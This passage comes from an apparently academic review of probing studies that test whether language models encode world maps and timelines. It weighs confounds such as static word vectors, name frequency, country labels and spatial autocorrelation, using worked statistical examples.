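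The paper also reports a stricter variant that first removes everything a country label predicts. In Llama-2-7B, removing the static GloVe part as well lowered the correlation within countries from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude, while removing random directions lowered it by only 0.01. Some of the model's information about where places lie within a country therefore overlaps with GloVe's, but most of it remains. Adding the static vectors to the full hidden states left R² at 0.88 for both coordinates, so GloVe gave a linear probe no location information beyond what Llama-2 already provided.

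Neither null, however, can show that the two representations share an origin. Suppose that one direction in the hidden state held the exact latitude of every place, that no other direction held any, and that static vectors could predict half the variance of latitude. The regression would then remove half of that direction's variance, and the probe's R² would fall from 1 to 0.5. The drop would count as real under both nulls, yet the original hidden state would have contained a perfect record of latitude, however the model acquired it. Two accurate representations of the same world always overlap, so the residual is more informative than the drop because it contains what static associations don't account for, at least in linear form.

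### Explained away, or explained?

On one reading, these results make a successful probe poor evidence that Llama-2 has a model of the world. A probe also finds a rough map in GloVe, and few people would say that GloVe has such a model. Barenholtz's early version says that "linear decodability alone does not distinguish a representational move beyond text". The current version keeps this conclusion and extends it to success on held-out names. It recommends that researchers report static vectors on the same items beside any probe result, and say how large the model's lead is and whether the model sorts places more finely in the same way or has a different kind of structure.

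On the other reading, a system trained on text acquires its map through associations. Karkada and colleagues present the statistics as the cause of the geometry, and suggest that models may gain a form of perceptual grounding from text in the same way. There is a parallel debate about people. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argue from word embeddings that a geographical map does not strictly require spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory, and that general associative learning may help to form cognitive maps. If that is right, a representation could come from word associations and still be a map.

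The two readings are about different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The first is about what a probe score can prove, and it is right. A score of 0.5 or 0.6 on these places requires only recurring words and their associations, and 0.8 requires little more than information about which article a name belongs to. The second is about where the map comes from. The evidence favours it, because the theory gives a mechanism and vectors learned from associations come close to a 7-billion-parameter model once the intended place is specified. Neither reading establishes whether Llama-2's lead on places comes from better associations or from something else.

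Barenholtz is cautious about that lead. The largest model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, and larger models may encode more than a coarse sorting. The simplest baseline averages word vectors, which discards word order, so it probably understates what associations can do. The overlap analysis is linear and would miss any nonlinear structure the two representations share.

Cases where association and geography disagree would help settle the matter. Barenholtz proposes items whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours imply. A sharper test would train a small transformer on texts about the invented cities that mention every pair equally often and state only the directions between them. GloVe mostly fails on such texts. If a probe found the right layout in the transformer's hidden states, the model must have used the directions stated in the sentences.

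## Can frequency, population or fame stand in for place and time?

How often English-language text mentions a name is related to location, because it mentions rich countries more than poor ones, and probably to date as well. This creates two problems. The first is a confound, because a probe could gain accuracy by picking up how common a name is instead of where the place lies. The second is selection, because the datasets contain mostly well-known places and people. The scores therefore mostly measure performance on famous names, and would do so even if the vectors contained no information about frequency.

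### How frequency gets into the vectors

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia to separate frequency from meaning. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so static embeddings trained on the shuffled text could not learn that "Lima" is more closely related to "Peru" than to "spoon". The similarity of two words still depended on how common they were. Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText all gave frequent words similar vectors, in all 78 combinations of training settings that the team tried. In vectors trained on the unshuffled text, too, the top two principal components largely followed frequency. A ridge probe can therefore read frequency easily, because its penalty mainly shrinks the contribution of low-variance components.

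Word frequency can also distort measures of meaning. Valentini and colleagues deleted sentences containing "he" until the word was rare, then measured whether other words were closer to "she" or to "he". In GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess".

Hidden states show a related effect. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, took ten sentences for each of 500 words, computed BERT's vector for the word in each sentence, and measured the radius of the smallest sphere around the ten vectors. The radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at 0.63. For country names, the spheres were largest in North America. The average radius was 92% of North America's for Europe and the Middle East, 91% for Asia, 89% for South America and 85% for Africa. Country names from some regions might appear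 in more varied sentences than those from others, so the researchers also put every name into identical sentences, such as one about visiting a country and trying its cuisine. North America still had the largest spheres, but the averages for the other regions were all between 87% and 92% of its radius.

A probe for coordinates gets only one vector per name, so it can't measure a radius, but it could detect whether the name is a single token. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT has single tokens for 39% of North American cities with more than 100,000 people and 27% of European ones, but for fewer than 6% on any other continent. The United Kingdom has such tokens for 46 of its 67 large cities, and Nigeria for two of its 92. A vector that encoded only whether a city's name is a single token would therefore carry some information about its continent.

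Models also seem able to use what they learn about fame. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 400 locations occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens of public training text for the OLMo family of models. They then asked the models which of two locations was more popular. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking correlated with the counts at 0.86.

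### Can a probe read population?

Liétard and colleagues trained probes to predict population from the same vectors they had used for coordinates, and compared them with probes trained on shuffled populations. For cities, the neural probe reduced the squared error by 62% to 71% with the five language models and by 51% with Word2Vec. The lasso reduced it by 40% to 55% with the language models and by 63% with Word2Vec. For countries, the lasso performed poorly, with reductions ranging from 37% with GPT-2 to −24% with Word2Vec, where its error was higher than the control's.

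These percentages look better than they are because, as with the coordinate results, a neural probe trained on shuffled labels scatters its guesses, which inflates the control's error. If that scatter made the control's squared error twice the variance of the populations, a reduction of 70% would correspond to an R² of only 0.40. The 37% for GPT-2 is suspect too, because its error on the real task was the largest of all. The results do suggest that city vectors contain some information about size, which a probe for location could use if size correlated with location, but they don't show that any probe does so.

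### Wealth or frequency? A partial correlation

When two properties go together, a partial correlation estimates how closely one of them would track the vectors if the other were held constant. The method is to predict both variables of interest from the confound, subtract the predictions, and correlate what is left. With simple correlations in hand, one can get the answer directly:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

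The three numbers needed for an example come from Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*. For each country, they averaged the cosine similarity between BERT's vector for its name and its vectors for other countries' names. A low average means that BERT keeps the country distinct. France had a similarity of 0.7 or more with 21 other countries, Haiti with 59. Across countries, this average (*x*) correlated with gross domestic product (*y*) at −0.28. Frequency in the training text (*z*) explained 8% of the variance in *x*, which is a correlation of −0.283, and it correlated with gross domestic product at 0.82. So

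$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{-0.28 - (-0.283)(0.82)}{\sqrt{(1-0.08)(1-0.672)}} = \frac{-0.048}{0.549} \approx -0.09$$

Wealth explains 8% of the variance in distinctiveness, and less than 1% when frequency is held constant. The second figure is rough because the published correlations may not cover exactly the same countries, but it fits the researchers' view that frequency is the cause and wealth is only correlated with it.

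But holding wealth constant also reduces the correlation between frequency and distinctiveness, from −0.28 to about −0.10. Wealth and frequency correlate at 0.82, so controlling for either one leaves little of the other's correlation with distinctiveness, and these correlations can't show which of them matters. The case for frequency rests on other evidence, such as the shuffled Wikipedia, where wealth can have no effect.

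### One number is not enough for a map

The same formula limits how much of a map frequency could explain. Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.88 for latitude implies a correlation of at least 0.94 between the probe's predictions and the truth. For the partial correlation to fall to zero, the product of frequency's correlations with latitude and with the predictions would have to be at least 0.94. Neither correlation can exceed 1, so both would have to be at least 0.94. The same would have to hold for longitude, which the probe predicts equally well, but frequency is a single number and can't rise steadily both from south to north and from west to east.

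The real correlations appear to be tiny. Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million documents from The Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained, and found 15 million matches. The counts had no significant correlation with longitude and a positive correlation with latitude (*p* = 0.06). For 200 to 300 countries and territories, that *p*-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 to 0.13, or less than 2% of the variance. Logarithms of the counts might do somewhat better. A curved relationship might too, and a linear probe could pick it up if separate directions in the hidden state represented rare, middling and common names. But nothing here comes near 0.88. The sphere sizes for Europe and Asia are also almost equal, so a probe relying on such a signal would confuse Portugal with Japan.

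Frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation for dates, because a date is a single number and one correlated variable could predict it. To produce the R² of 0.78 for year of death by itself, frequency would need a correlation with date of at least 0.88, and nobody seems to have published that correlation for these people. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only the 350 most famous people per decade, which may itself have created a correlation. Barenholtz's counts by period show when that limit took effect, with about 347 people per decade between 1600 and 1814 but only about 33 per decade between 935 BC and AD 1150. The dataset therefore includes nearly everyone on record from the early period, but only the top 350 out of a very large number from the 1990s. Someone who died recently needed much more fame to be included than someone who died in the year 900, and a probe could use that difference.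 But an ancient name that survives may be one that writers have mentioned for two thousand years, so even the direction of the correlation is uncertain.

### Do larger models know the world more evenly?

Godey and colleagues also tested whether increasing model size reduces the differences in performance between regions. R² on the world places rose from 0.34 for Pythia with 14 million parameters to 0.55 at 160 million and 0.75 at 2.8 billion, using the prompt "Where is X in the world?" Errors fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. Multilingual models scored slightly lower than comparable models trained mainly on English.

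They measure unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when every country has the same average error. It rose with model size, so they conclude that larger models are more geographically biased. However, the coefficient depends on the ratios between errors, not on their size. If a larger model cuts one country's error from 20 to 12 and another's from 10 to 4, both countries gain and the gap narrows from 10 to 8. Yet the coefficient rises by half, because the larger error is now three times the smaller one instead of twice. "More biased" here means that errors fell by a larger percentage in well-covered countries.

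They then correlated the error for each place with several possible causes. Errors were larger in the south, though less so in larger models. They were somewhat smaller in countries whose names occur more often in The Pile, except in the smallest model, where the correlation was not significant. Errors did not vary with the population of the place itself. This is a little surprising, since a country's population and the number of times its name appears correlate at 0.52.

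Part of this pattern could come from the probe rather than the model, because the probe pulls predictions toward the training average, as it does when it puts American towns in the Atlantic. That average lies well north of the equator. On average, a well-fitted linear probe predicts only R² times a place's true deviation from the mean. With an R² of 0.34, it would put a place 50 degrees south of the mean about 33 degrees too far north, and a place 5 degrees south about 3 degrees too far north. At an R² of 0.75, the first error would shrink to 12 or 13 degrees. So southern places would have larger errors, and the difference would fade in larger models, even if every model represented all regions equally well. Countries mentioned often in The Pile probably also have more places in the dataset, which gives the probe more labelled examples there.

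Godey and colleagues report only simple correlations. Partial correlations that controlled for distance from the training mean and the number of training places per country would help separate these explanations. The reported correlations also involve the size of the errors, whereas a confound would have to predict the coordinates themselves.

### What the scores say about obscure places

Gurnee and Tegmark's threshold of 5,000 page views over three years is fairly lenient, since it works out to fewer than five views a day. Mozafari and colleagues provide a check, at least for OLMo, on whether page views reflect how often a place's name appears in the training text. Their 400 locations were the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent in a random sample of 5,000. Page views and training-text counts had a rank correlation of 0.83 across all 400 locations, 0.70 within the frequent group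 and −0.02 within the rare one. For people, the corresponding figures were 0.82, 0.56 and 0.00. The overall correlations are so high partly because the middle of the sample was left out. Page views can therefore separate well-known places from obscure ones, which is all that a threshold has to do, but they would be a poor measure of frequency among obscure places.

Scores are probably lower for names that a model has rarely seen. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that linear representations of facts, such as the link between a singer and a band, formed at predictable frequency thresholds during training and were associated with accurate recall. If the same is true of location, a linear probe will fail on places below some frequency threshold, and a dataset that leaves out most of those places will hide the failure.

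Barenholtz provides the most direct evidence about fame by scoring the same probes separately on held-out names with and without an entity vector. The table gives R².

| Vectors | Latitude, with | Latitude, without | Longitude, with | Longitude, without | Year of death, with | Year of death, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
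| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Llama-2-7B's R² drops from about 0.89 for places with an entity vector to 0.70 for places without one. Only 695 of the 6,690 test places lack a vector, so the overall score stays close to the higher figure. But Llama-2's lead over GloVe is about as large for places without entity vectors (0.36 for latitude and 0.43 for longitude) as for places with them (0.41 and 0.35), so what the layers add is not limited to the best-known places.

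Having an entity vector is only a rough sign of fame. The vectors come from an April 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Barenholtz matched places to them by title, so a place may lack one because someone wrote or renamed its article later. All of these places passed the page-view threshold, so the drop of 0.19 is a difference among better-known places and would presumably be larger for a random village.

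For year of death, most of the drop in R² is an effect of the metric. The people without an entity vector died within a narrower range of dates (a standard deviation of 396 years against 482), and R² falls when the range narrows even if the errors stay the same. Barenholtz notes that part of the difference is mechanical. Multiplying each published standard deviation by the square root of 1 − R² gives the typical error in years, which is hardly any larger for the less famous people. It rises from about 204 to 224 for Llama-2-7B, stays at about 250 for Pythia, and falls from about 330 to 307 for GloVe.

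### Running the missing controls

A baseline from frequency and population would follow Garg's procedure for spelling, but replace the n-grams with the logarithm of the name's count in the model's training text and the logarithm of the place's population. Conditional probing would then show how much the hidden state adds to those two numbers. Since it isn't obvious which simple inputs belong in the baseline, Garg recommends a series of baselines, each with more inputs than the last. Here, the series could start with frequency alone, then add population, then spelling. No published study seems to have done this for coordinates or dates.

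The hard part is counting how often each name appears in the training text. Llama-2's training text is not public, so the test would have to use Pythia or OLMo. Names are also ambiguous. Godey and colleagues counted only countries because a search for the Swiss town of Fully would mostly find the English word "fully". Mozafari and colleagues had another language model discard ambiguous aliases before they counted. This is workable for a few thousand names, but it does not separate Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

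Matching places by frequency avoids having to model how frequency and location are related. One would sort the places into narrow frequency bands, draw the same number from each continent within each band, and train and test the probe on this smaller set. Frequency then carries no information about the continent, so a probe that still separates continents must rely on something else. For people, one would use centuries instead of continents. Matching excludes the most famous places, because few towns in Oceania are mentioned as often as London. It, too, seems not to have been tried on maps or timelines. Barenholtz's frequency-matched word sets control only for the frequency of the words removed from GloVe, not for that of the places.

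Selection needs a different correction, reweighting the test items. If a kind of place makes up 10% of the test set but 50% of the places of interest, each such place counts five times as much, and the others count proportionally less. Using Barenholtz's figures for latitude, and assuming that places with and without an entity vector have the same mean and spread, Llama-2-7B would score about 0.80 if half of all places lacked an entity vector, and about 0.72 if nine out of ten did. Nobody appears to have published a reweighted score for these datasets. Reweighting also can't correct for the places that the threshold removed, because the test set has no examples of them to weight. Measuring how a model does on those would mean taking the places with fewer than 5,000 views from DBpedia and running the existing probe on them.

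## Does the probe find coordinates or only countries and centuries?

Unlike frequency, which is a single number, country membership consists of more than 200 yes-or-no facts. A probe could build a good map from these facts alone.

Gurnee and Tegmark expect Llama-2 to have a nearly orthogonal feature for each country, so they could not rule out that the geometry comes from the probe rather than the model. An example with three countries is enough to work out how well such a probe could score.

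### Three countries worked out

Take again a model that marks French, Italian and Egyptian places with right-angled vectors of length one, $u_F$, $u_I$ and $u_E$. The hidden state of a place *x* is

$$h(x) = 1_F(x)\,u_F + 1_I(x)\,u_I + 1_E(x)\,u_E$$

where $1_F(x)$ is 1 if the place is in France and 0 otherwise. Let $m_F$, $m_I$ and $m_E$ be the mean latitudes of the three countries in the training data. The probe can use them as weights:

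$$w = m_F u_F + m_I u_I + m_E u_E$$

The dot product of $u_F$ with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is 0, so $w \cdot h(x)$ is exactly $m_F$ for any French place. An example with six cities shows how such a probe scores.

| City | True latitude | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 49 | 46 |
| Marseille | 43 | 46 |
| Milan | 45 | 43 |
| Naples | 41 | 43 |
| Cairo | 30 | 28 |
| Luxor | 26 | 28 |

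The mean latitude is 39, and the squared distances from it add up to 406. That total splits into a part between countries and a part within them:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}_{406} = \underbrace{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}_{372} + \underbrace{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{g(i)})^2}_{34}$$

The last term is also the probe's total squared error, because the probe predicts each country's mean. The probe's R² is therefore 1 − 34/406 = 372/406, or 0.92, which is the share of the variance that lies between countries. Statisticians call this share η². The equality is only approximate on new places, because the means come from the training places.

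### What a perfect label scores

Barenholtz calculated η² for the released data and compared the probes with a group oracle, which is given each item's true country or century and predicts that group's training average.

| | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between groups | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| Group oracle, R² | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, R² | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
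| Pythia-2.8B, R² | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Country labels alone are more than enough to produce Llama-2's score of 0.88, but this doesn't show that Llama-2 has only country labels. The oracle never gets a country wrong, whereas Llama-2 has to work out from a name which place is meant. Its score could therefore come from either imperfect country labels or imprecise coordinates.

The figure for centuries is even less informative about the model, because the groups are made by dividing up the target itself. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years. The standard deviation for everyone with an entity vector is 482 years, and (29/482)² is about 0.004. Almost any collection of dates over nearly 2,800 years would therefore have an η² near 0.996. Barenholtz correctly writes that a gain in R² here is a gain in placing people in the right century, but the same would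 be true of a model with a perfect timeline.

An oracle given only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later reaches an R² of 0.80, slightly higher than the Llama-2-7B probe. The probe is still fairly precise for most people, with half its errors under 95 years, but a minority of very large errors lowers its R².

### Order within a country or century

A better test removes the differences between groups. Barenholtz subtracts each group's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates what is left. A probe that reads only group labels makes the same prediction throughout a group, so it scores 0, while a perfect map or timeline scores 1.

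Low scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an imprecise map would get. Suppose the vectors contain a single noisy coordinate, with errors that are equally large everywhere and have nothing to do with countries. For a well-fitted linear probe, the within-group correlation is then

$$r_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(1-\eta^2)}{1 - R^2\,\eta^2}}$$

The table sets Barenholtz's measurements beside the values from this formula, which are approximate because the published inputs are rounded.

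| Vectors | Latitude, measured | Latitude, noisy map | Longitude, measured | Longitude, noisy map | Year, measured | Year, noisy timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Word2Vec | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For dates, the measurements agree with the noisy timeline almost exactly. Barenholtz concludes that no representation orders people meaningfully within centuries, which is true for practical purposes. But a probe that is typically off by most of a century can't reliably tell a death in 1820 from one in 1870, however the model stores dates. Pure century labels would give a within-century correlation of 0, and the measured 0.12 is about ten times the standard error with 7,316 people in the test. So the low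 correlation isn't evidence that Llama-2 stores only the century of each death. Labels for periods that straddle a century boundary, such as the reign of Louis XIV, could still produce that correlation.

For places, by contrast, every measured value lies well below the value for a noisy map, which suggests that all four sets of vectors treat countries partly as blocks. The language models do so less. Llama-2 reaches about three quarters of the expected correlation for latitude and a little over half for longitude, while GloVe reaches about a third or less for both. However, the assumption of equal errors everywhere is crude, and large countries dominate the result because places within them can be farthest apart.

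The Wikipedia entity vectors nearly match Llama-2 on overall R² for dates and also match it within centuries (0.14 against 0.12). For places, their within-country correlations are 0.25 for latitude and 0.11 for longitude, below Llama-2's 0.36 and 0.24 on the same names. Llama-2's lead on places therefore comes partly from ordering them better within countries.

Within continents, the correlations are much higher. For latitude, they are 0.80 for Llama-2, 0.64 for Pythia and 0.33 for GloVe. However, the country oracle reaches 0.92, so country information alone would be enough to produce correlations this high.

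### Why averaging by country raises the score

Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for all test places in the same country. This removes anything the probe got right about positions within a country, yet Llama-2's R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging predictions by century in the same way raised the R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94.

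The latitude errors show why. Before the replacement, the probe leaves 12% of the variance unexplained. Afterwards it leaves 7%, of which 4 points are the true spread of places around their country's mean and 3 points come from putting whole countries in slightly the wrong position. Those 3 points were also there before, so the other 9 points of the original error must have come from misplacing individual places relative to the rest of their country. Averaging removes those 9 points but adds the 4 points of true spread.

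The predictions for a country's places are scattered more widely than the places themselves. This would happen if the model encoded country labels and sometimes confused them, but also if it encoded coordinates with random errors and no countries. For example, if a satellite receiver had random errors of 500 km, its readings from Belgium would be scattered across much of western Europe, but their average would lie close to the middle of Belgium. Replacing each reading with that average would improve accuracy, even though the receiver has no information about countries.

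The replacement is also an improvement that the probe could never make by itself, because it requires the true country of every test place.

### Taking the countries out of the hidden states

If Llama-2's hidden states encoded only the country a place is in, removing the country information would leave nothing about location. Barenholtz tested this by fitting a ridge regression that predicts the hidden state from the country label alone, subtracting its predictions, and training a new probe on what remained. In effect, the subtraction removes each country's average vector from every place in that country. The same procedure applies to people, with centuries in place of countries.

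| Model | Probe trained on | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country *r* | R², year | Within-century *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Full hidden states | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Group means removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | Full hidden states | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | Group means removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

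R² would have fallen to about zero with any representation, so the fall is not evidence for country labels. Once all countries have the same average vector, a linear probe has to predict about the same average latitude for all of them, and it can explain only the 4% of the variance that lies within countries. Even a hidden state with the exact latitude of every place would give an R² of 0.04. With a correlation of 0.55, a probe can add at most 0.55² × 0.04, or about 0.01, which is what Barenholtz found.

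The within-country correlation of 0.55 shows that Llama-2's hidden states contain some linear information about where places lie within their countries. If they encoded only the country, there would be no such correlation. This information accounts for about 30% of the within-country variance in location.

The new probe orders places better, despite losing so much information, because it no longer has to tell countries apart. The full probe minimises the total error, and differences between countries account for 96% of the error at stake, so it relies heavily on whatever separates one country from another. For example, the hidden state for San José in California may partly resemble those of places in Costa Rica. The full probe has to give that resemblance a large weight, because it is a good guide to the location of most places that have it, and this moves the prediction for San José thousands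 of kilometres south-east. After the removal, a resemblance to Costa Rica no longer helps to predict anything, so the new probe can ignore it.

In an invented example, latitude has a variance of 100, with 96 between countries and 4 within them. One number in the hidden state is the mean latitude of the place's country, plus noise with a variance of 12. A second number is the place's distance north or south of that mean, plus noise with a variance of 8. The best probe on both numbers has an R² of 0.87 but a within-country correlation of only 0.20, because noise in the first number outweighs the signal in the second. Subtracting the country means leaves only noise in the first number, so a new probe fitted after the subtraction gives that number no weight, and the within-country correlation rises to 0.58.

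So 0.35 describes the published probe's map, and 0.55 describes how well a linear probe can recover latitude within countries from the same hidden states. If the states held just one noisy latitude that served both between and within countries, subtracting the means should leave the correlation roughly unchanged, as it did for centuries (0.12 to 0.13). The rise for places suggests that position within a country has its own directions in the hidden state.

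Those directions probably have little variance. When Barenholtz restricted the full probe to the top 300 principal components, Llama-2's R² barely changed, but the within-country correlations dropped from 0.35 to 0.29 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.18 for longitude.

Some of this information may reflect little geographical knowledge, since a name such as "Iowa's Dallas County" already includes the state. Some of it also overlaps with GloVe, as the earlier removal of static vectors showed for Llama-2. In Pythia, also removing the static vectors lowers the correlations from 0.47 and 0.49 to 0.37 and 0.34. For people, the same step leaves almost no within-century correlation. It falls from 0.13 to 0.03 in Llama-2 and from 0.09 to 0.00 in Pythia.

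The separate dataset of US places offers another check. Every place in it has the same country label, so a probe that relied on that label would score 0. Gurnee and Tegmark got 0.80 with the 7B model and 0.86 with the 70B model. But the probe could be relying on states instead. Most states are small compared with the whole country, so an oracle that knew only each place's state would probably score above 0.9.

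### A mesh of regions

Gurnee and Tegmark saw this difficulty. They tested their probes on countries left out of training, took the outcome as weak evidence for a real map, and admitted that a hierarchy of membership features that don't follow national borders could explain it too. Their own guess about the structure, which they call a conjecture, combines regions with coordinates. They propose a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model represents a place as a mixture of its nearest reference points at several scales, perhaps continents, countries and provinces. In symbols,

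$$h(x) \approx \sum_{\ell} \sum_{k} a_{\ell k}(x)\, u_{\ell k}$$

where $u_{\ell k}$ is the vector for reference point *k* at scale ℓ, and the strength $a_{\ell k}(x)$ is above zero only for the points nearest to *x*.

The graded strengths distinguish a mesh from a set of labels. Suppose that at one scale there is a reference point every 10 degrees of latitude. Rome, at 42° N, would be 0.8 of the point at 40° and 0.2 of the point at 50°. A linear probe that has learned the latitudes of the reference points gets 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42, whereas a label for the nearest point would give 40. Rome's vector would also overlap with those of places between 30° and 60°, which share a reference point with it, so the vectors would contain some of the geography even without a probe. Relations over longer distances would have to come from the coarser scales.

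They expected larger models to have more reference points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods within cities. They also suggested following a model through training to see whether separate membership features gradually form a coherent geometry.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later found something close to a one-dimensional mesh, though for a quantity unrelated to geography. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and at most counts two features are active. Combining the two or three active features reproduces the average hidden states for all 150 counts quite closely. Those states form a twisting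 curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

A linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model stores the count along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of one object. If places work the same way, the distinction between regions and coordinates partly disappears, because enough overlapping regions make a continuous map. But places may not work that way. The model computes the count from the text in front of it and needs an accurate count to break lines correctly, whereas placing a town 300 km from its true position would make its predictions worse on few texts.

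Karkada and colleagues offer an alternative theory without regions. In it, co-occurrence that falls off with distance produces long and short waves across the map. Position within a country would depend on the shorter waves, which have less variance, so a continuous map could also lose within-country order when a probe has only the top 300 components. The three accounts make different predictions in other cases.

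| Case | Country labels | Mesh of regions | Continuous coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring towns on either side of a border | Clearly different vectors | Similar vectors, unless the mesh follows borders | Similar vectors |
| Strength of a regional feature along a road | Constant, then a sudden drop at the border | Gradual rise and fall, overlapping with the next feature | No preferred centres |
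| Order within countries after removing country means | None | Some | Some |

Only the last of these has published results for Llama-2, and they are evidence against the probe reading only country labels. The border test would be easy to run. Strasbourg in France and Kehl in Germany face each other across the Rhine. A probe that read only country labels would put them at the centres of their countries, more than 700 km apart, while a mesh or a continuous map would place them close together. Researchers would need many such pairs, and equally close pairs of towns within one country for comparison. A jump at the border would not prove that the model uses labels, because texts about Strasbourg and Kehl differ in language and politics, so a map made from word associations might also have a gap there.

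Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer terms for this distinction. A presence-coding feature detects whether something is the case, such as whether a place is in France, while a value-coding feature holds a quantity, such as latitude. They also trained a small network that does work with coordinates. Its task was to give the direction from one large US city to another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network couldn't learn the map from how often cities occurred together. Subtracting coordinates is an easy way to do the task, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

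Prieto and colleagues' definition of value coding is too generous to settle the question for Llama-2, because it requires only that a linear function of the hidden state approximate the quantity. The three right-angled country vectors at the start meet that requirement for latitude. Their ablation is much stronger evidence. When they removed more than 90% of the dimensions, keeping only the directions that hold the coordinates, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed just the coordinate directions, it fell to 22%, no better than guessing among four quadrants. A network that relied on a separate label for each city should have failed when only the coordinate directions were left.

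For Llama-2, an easier step would be to repeat Barenholtz's removal of group means with progressively smaller groups, first states and provinces, then counties. If the order within countries comes from province labels, the correlation should vanish once the province means are removed. A mesh or a continuous map should leave some order at every scale until the differences between places are too small to detect given the probe's errors. The US dataset suits this test because it has nearly 30,000 places whose states are known.

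## What happens when whole regions or periods are held out?

A probe can use a country's average position only if its training data include labelled places from that country. The scores for world places come from a random split, which puts places from nearly every country in both the training and test sets. A stricter test withholds a whole country, continent or century from the training data and checks whether the probe can still place names from it.

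### Near things are alike

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. A common measure of it is Moran's I:

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value at place *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if places *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For example, six towns along a road might get between 2 and 10 centimetres of rain in July, with a mean of 6 and squared deviations that add up to 58. The towns form five neighbouring pairs, and the formula counts each pair in both directions, so the weights add up to 10.

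| Rainfall in road order | Products of neighbours' deviations | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 12 + 6 − 4 + 6 + 12 = 32 | 0.66 |
| 3, 10, 8, 2, 4, 9 | −12 + 8 − 8 + 8 − 6 = −10 | −0.21 |

The top row's score is (6/10) × (64/58), or 0.66. The bottom row has the same six values in a jumbled order, and its score is close to −0.2, which is −1/(*n* − 1), the average for values with no spatial pattern.

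Autocorrelation matters for probes because a random split leaves a test town's neighbours in the training data. With 80% of the places in training, there is a 99% chance that they include at least one of the town's three nearest neighbours. If the roughly 31,700 training places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset were scattered at random over the earth's land, the nearest one would be about 34 km away on average. Real places cluster, so it is usually closer. Because neighbouring places share vocabulary, a ridge probe can roughly estimate a town's location by giving it the coordinates of the training places it most resembles. This only requires the vectors to be right locally, so they could represent Peru and Ecuador in unrelated ways with little effect on the score.

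### Blocks, buffers and the case against them

Researchers who map soils and forests met this problem earlier. In *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017) used the nine training points with the most similar terrain, vegetation and weather to predict where a forest harvester would damage the ground in Finland. To test this method fairly, they deleted every training point within a certain radius of each test point. Accuracy fell as the radius grew. Deleting the same number of training points at random had almost no effect, so the loss came from the distance, not the smaller training set. The two results differed by up to about 40%.

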